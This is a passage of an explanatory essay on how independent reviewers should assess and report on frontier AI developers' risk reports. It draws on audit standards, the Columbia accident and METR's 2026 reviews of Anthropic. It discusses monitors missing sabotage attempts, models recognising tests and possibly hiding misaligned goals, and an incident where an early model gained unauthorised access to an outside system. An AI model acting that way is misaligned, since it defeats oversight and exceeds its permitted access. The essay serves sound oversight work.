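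If a company warns of a catastrophe but changes nothing, a reviewer can't tell from that alone whether its leaders are sincere. They may not believe their own warnings, or they may believe that a less careful rival would take the lead if they slowed down. The reviewer could look for precautions the company can take without losing its lead, such as better security for the model's weights. If the leaders won't fund those, their stated fear is hard to believe.

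The same tests apply to people who say there is little to fear. Alexander notes that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, says he isn't worried, and that he also runs a $3 billion AI company. That gives LeCun a financial reason to play down the risk. But he dismissed these fears years before he founded the company, so his record supports his sincerity, just as the 2013 discussion supports Amodei's. Both men probably believe what they say, though they can't both be right about the size of the risk.

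## Reaching and reporting a verdict

After checking the records and questioning the staff, the reviewer has to turn the findings into a conclusion that other people can use. The reviewer should first mark each claim as verified, asserted only by the developer, or currently impossible for anyone to check. Otherwise, readers may trust an engineer's confident answer as much as a recount of raw records.

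The invented agent that maintains a developer's software can serve as an example again. Its developer promises less than a 1% chance that the agent will expose customer data or cause a long outage in the next six months. The developer has now removed the agent's access to the old backup, and the reviewer has run some new tests.

| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't reach customer data | Verified, after a correction | The reviewer checked the live permissions |
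| No other agent can reach the backup | Asserted | The developer's written answer |
| The monitor catches 95% of harmful actions | False for hard cases | It caught 35 of the reviewer's 50 (70%) |
| Engineers stop bad changes | Partly verified | They stopped 12 of 20 planted faults (60%) |
| The agent won't attempt sabotage in real use | Nobody could check | It sometimes recognised the tests |

A count of the rows does not show that the system is mostly safe. The monitor misses 30% of sabotage attempts and the engineers miss 40%, so if their misses are independent, 12% of attempts get past both (0.3 × 0.4). Assuming the agent makes at most one attempt in six months, the promise about outages holds only if the chance of that attempt is below about 8% (0.01 / 0.12). If the engineers approve whatever the monitor lets through, the limit falls to about 3% (0.01 / 0.3).

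The developer's 2,000 clean tests can't establish either figure. Even if the agent had never recognised a test, the results would be compatible with one attempt in about 700 tasks, and it may do thousands of tasks in six months. The reviewer should report that the agent can't reach customer data and that nobody has shown the chance of an outage to be below 1%, without implying that the review found the agent dangerous.

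### What financial auditors can say

Financial auditors have standard terms for these situations. International Standard on Auditing 705 sets out three alternatives to a clean, or unqualified, opinion. The last column gives invented equivalents for a risk report.

| Opinion | When an auditor gives it | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The accounts are fair in all important respects | The report's claims and evidence hold up |
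| Qualified | The accounts are fair except for an important but contained error or gap in the evidence | The claims hold up, except the monitor's detection rate |
| Adverse | Errors are so important and widespread that the accounts mislead | The safeguards that the argument depends on don't work |
| Disclaimer | The auditor lacks evidence that could affect the accounts throughout, and gives no opinion | The developer withheld the incident logs and test records |

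Auditors also distinguish two levels of assurance, based on how thoroughly they checked. Reasonable assurance means high but not absolute confidence, and the auditor states a conclusion directly, such as "the accounts are fair". Limited assurance takes less work, mostly questioning management and checking for figures that look odd. The auditor then says only that nothing came to light suggesting the accounts were wrong.

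An AI reviewer can honestly give reasonable assurance today on a few narrow facts, such as how many runs a test had when the records are complete. The reviewer can usually offer at most limited assurance, with qualifications, that a risk report fairly represents its evidence. An unqualified opinion giving reasonable assurance that a frontier system is safe would be dishonest. Financial auditors have to look for fraud as well as error, and no AI review can yet rule out serious deception by the developer. "Safe" also has no agreed criteria comparable to accounting standards.

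Better access doesn't remove these limits. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who objected that METR's six embedded researchers cannot audit a frontier lab and will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He is probably right that six people cannot audit a whole company, though they can answer a narrow question well.

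An adverse opinion is easier to justify than a favourable one, because one counterexample can disprove a claim that a thousand passed tests could not establish. A reviewer may also give a personal judgement that the overall risk is low, but should call it a judgement, because readers who see the word "audit" will otherwise assume that it rests on an auditor's work.

### Who has to prove what

A verdict on incomplete evidence depends on who bears the burden of proof. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on February 1, 2003, killing its seven astronauts, because a piece of foam had damaged its left wing during launch. During the flight, engineers worried about the foam strike and asked for images of the wing, but managers did not pursue their requests.

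The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when the usual rule was to prove that it was safe. The engineers needed images to show that there was damage, but managers wanted evidence that images were needed before they would seek them. The Board thought that a rescue by another shuttle, though risky, might have been feasible if NASA had discovered the damage early enough.

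An AI developer can reverse the burden of proof in the same way. Suppose a reviewer suspects that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, and the developer replies that there is no evidence of this. If the developer has never measured it and won't let the reviewer do so, the developer is responsible for the lack of evidence, and the reviewer should count the developer's claim as unsupported.

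A reviewer can demand proof that no developer could supply. To show with 95% confidence that an agent does something catastrophic in fewer than one run in 10 million, a developer would need about 30 million runs without a catastrophe, all under conditions like those of real use. If every developer fails for lack of such proof, careful developers get the same verdict as careless ones and have less reason to be careful. The public may also lose useful systems, and developers may stop inviting reviewers.

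It is fairest for the developer to bear the burden of proof, but to a standard that both sides fix before the review. The standard should be higher when the possible harm is larger or harder to undo. A reviewer who raises a doubt should make it specific. The developer should then answer it with evidence, run the test that would settle it, or accept a weaker verdict. Columbia's managers didn't need a proof of safety to justify taking pictures of the shuttle, because the pictures would have taken little effort compared with what was at stake, the shuttle and its crew.

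### METR's March review of Claude Opus 4.6

METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show that a reviewer can agree with a conclusion and still fault the argument for it. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) rated claims on whether Anthropic had explained the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with the claim.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the misaligned actions of Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". It was uncertain about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. METR had two large objections:

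- The model might have recognised the tests, and Anthropic had not studied in depth how often this happened or how it changed the model's behaviour.
- Anthropic had little evidence of what the model couldn't do. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

METR read all five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public report and got answers to more than two dozen questions, so secrecy was not the main obstacle. METR learned from one answer that some experiments on the model's ability to do suspicious tasks unnoticed were flawed, and that the model probably did worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught problems in the other experiments.

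Anthropic revised its report after seeing a draft of the review, and METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. METR also moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's training was relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals. METR still wanted the report to state the assumption, as the 2025 version had, that no other major AI developer was using Claude at scale, possibly with weaker safeguards.

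METR said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence was weaker than METR could have known, because in January 2026 an early version of the same model had gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company missed this incident in a search of about 141,000 transcripts and found it only in August, after coming across more transcripts while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe.

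The incident doesn't overturn METR's verdict, because the test's instructions had described a simulation and the incident happened before the public release. But a reviewer who relies on the absence of known incidents should say who looked for them and how. Evidence from public use also comes too late to inform the decision to release.

### The May review and the missing answer

In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development (R&D). In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the claim but said the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate to establish it.

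Anthropic's main evidence was again the survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether, with modest improvements to the software around it, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which the survey defined as less than a 50% chance, so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 0.1%. Anthropic also contacted only the five people whose answers implied that the model was more capable, which could have put pressure on them to lower their estimates. METR had no reason to think that any pressure was strong, but it saw only summaries of those conversations.

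An outside review can repeat a developer's mistake as well as catch it. Anthropic reported that none of the five survey participants believed the model met the threshold, but one never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR's March review repeated the error, stating that all five had changed their answers. METR found the mistake only when it returned to the survey for its second review.

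METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the original report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. METR therefore reported two separate findings, that Anthropic had not proved its claim and that the claim was probably true. This handles the burden of proof well, because the developer gets no credit for evidence it didn't supply and the public still learns what the reviewer thinks.

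METR assumed Anthropic would correct the count and add the word "modest" to its description of the survey question, and published a second version of the review on that basis. METR (2026) sensibly tells readers to use the original, which describes the report as METR first received it.

### The reviews of the August report

Anthropic's next risk report covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that the company used internally. Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to a Japanese trade news report, ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. METR had raised this point as part of its main objection in March, although Anthropic may have reached the same view independently.

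Jurkovic and colleagues call METR's October review of the misalignment section "relatively lightweight". In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarizes METR's position as questioning the methodology but agreeing that the risk is low. The reviewers saw only Anthropic's own report, so their agreement should count for less than it would after a deeper review.

The November review came out of a much deeper study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which METR dates from August to October 2026. The results appear in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI systems building better AI systems). METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's own contribution to the research probably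 explained most of the acceleration.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models of July 15 might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This dispute may matter more than the agreement, because an early warning is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low.

METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, along with some of the findings that most influenced METR's view of the risk. Outsiders can see what METR concluded on these points but can't check its reasons.

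### What a redaction statement should say

A statement that the developer "redacted some confidential information" is nearly useless, because readers can't tell whether the redaction hid a customer's name or a failure rate. METR's statement in its pilot with four developers was better. It said that, except where the report noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions. But readers must still trust METR's judgment of what is important, without knowing how much is missing.

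METR's March review gave more detail about the five redactions in Anthropic's report. METR thought that Anthropic could have published some of the information in one redaction with little downside, and that the label on another should have mentioned operational security. METR also disclosed that it had reworded its description of one minor issue because of Anthropic's publication review.

For its November review, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction powers and whether any findings depended significantly on what it removed. A useful statement should cover:

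- how many passages the developer removed, from its own report and from the review, and roughly what they concern
- the developer's reason for each removal, and whether the reviewer agrees
- whether the reviewer read the removed material
- which conclusions depend on it, and whether a reader who saw it would probably be more or less worried

The last item matters most. A reviewer can write "We can't publish the evidence for this finding, but it makes us more concerned than the public text suggests," which helps the reader a great deal and reveals no secret. The reviewer should also mention important information missing from the developer's report. In March, METR marked several issues as resolved by private correspondence, so readers at least knew that an unpublished explanation existed.

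### When the reviewers disagree

Suppose five reviewers estimate the chance of a serious outage at 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 2% and 15%. The median is 1% and the average is 3.9%, and publishing either figure alone would hide the fact that one reviewer is far more worried than the rest. (These numbers are invented.)

Like the staff they interview, reviewers should write down their estimates and reasons before any discussion. If one reviewer's estimate is higher because they have read a log that the others haven't, the others should read it. If reviewers still disagree after seeing the same evidence, the report should give the range of estimates and let the dissenter explain the higher figure in their own words. The developer should have no more power to edit a dissent than to edit the main findings. Members of the US National Transportation Safety Board can already attach dissenting statements to its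 accident reports.

A team that insists on one agreed text tends to settle on vague words. METR's November review calls it "plausible" that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who described the investigators as her colleagues, wrote that from her reading it looked as though the "dramatic acceleration" threshold had already been crossed. She may have been talking about newer models, so the two statements may not conflict. But if members of a review team hold the stronger view, readers should be able to find it in the report and not only on social media.

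### Following up

Each recommendation should name the person responsible, a deadline and the evidence that would show it was complete. METR recommended in March that Anthropic expand monitoring of its coding tool, Claude Code, from 10% of activity to closer to 100%. To follow up, a reviewer would ask for the new percentage, check it against usage records and find out which activity the monitor still didn't cover.

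The reviewer should then publish the status of every recommendation, including which ones the developer rejected and why. It helps to distinguish recommendations the developer says it has carried out from those the reviewer has confirmed. The National Transportation Safety Board publicly classifies responses to its recommendations in a similar way, which makes an unsatisfactory reply harder to forget.

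A drop in the number of open issues may show only that the developer's report has improved, as in METR's 2025 review. In the follow-up, the reviewer should state whether the developer changed the system, changed the text or only explained something. The reviewer should also confirm that the developer made the corrections it promised. METR said it would publish a further review if changes in the final versions materially affected its opinion.

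### How people misuse a sound review

A developer can quote a careful review as approval. In its May verdict, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate, and a press release could accurately quote the first finding while leaving out the second. Reviewers can make this harder by stating the limit before the verdict in the same sentence, as in "Although the report's evidence is inadequate, we agree on other grounds that the risk is very low."

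Critics can misquote a review too. FoxxeLabs' *Major Safety Issues Found in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 Following Independent Review* presents support for chemical weapons development as one of three major issues METR identified in March. METR's review was about sabotage and doesn't discuss chemical weapons. METR also agreed that the risk was very low, which a reader would not guess from the headline.

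People may also apply a verdict to a later system. METR notes in its May review that neither the review nor Anthropic's report covers Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. The verdict METR published on November 5 concerned models as of July 15, and METR had already evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, before publishing it. Anthropic has argued since 2025 that its assessments extend to future models within a stated scope, and in March METR mostly agreed. Extending an assessment this way is reasonable if somebody checks that each new model falls within the scope. Reviewers should name the model versions and the date in the title, and state in the summary which changes would make the verdict lapse.

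Other people will cite the review second-hand and leave out its limits. For example, "capabilities are advancing twice as fast" sounds like a measurement, but METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times. A reviewer can't stop everyone from doing this, but it can bind the developer by contract. American securities law requires a company to get an accountant's written consent before naming them as having certified part of the registration statement for a share offering. A review agreement could similarly let the developer cite the verdict only with the reviewer's own one-sentence account of its limits.
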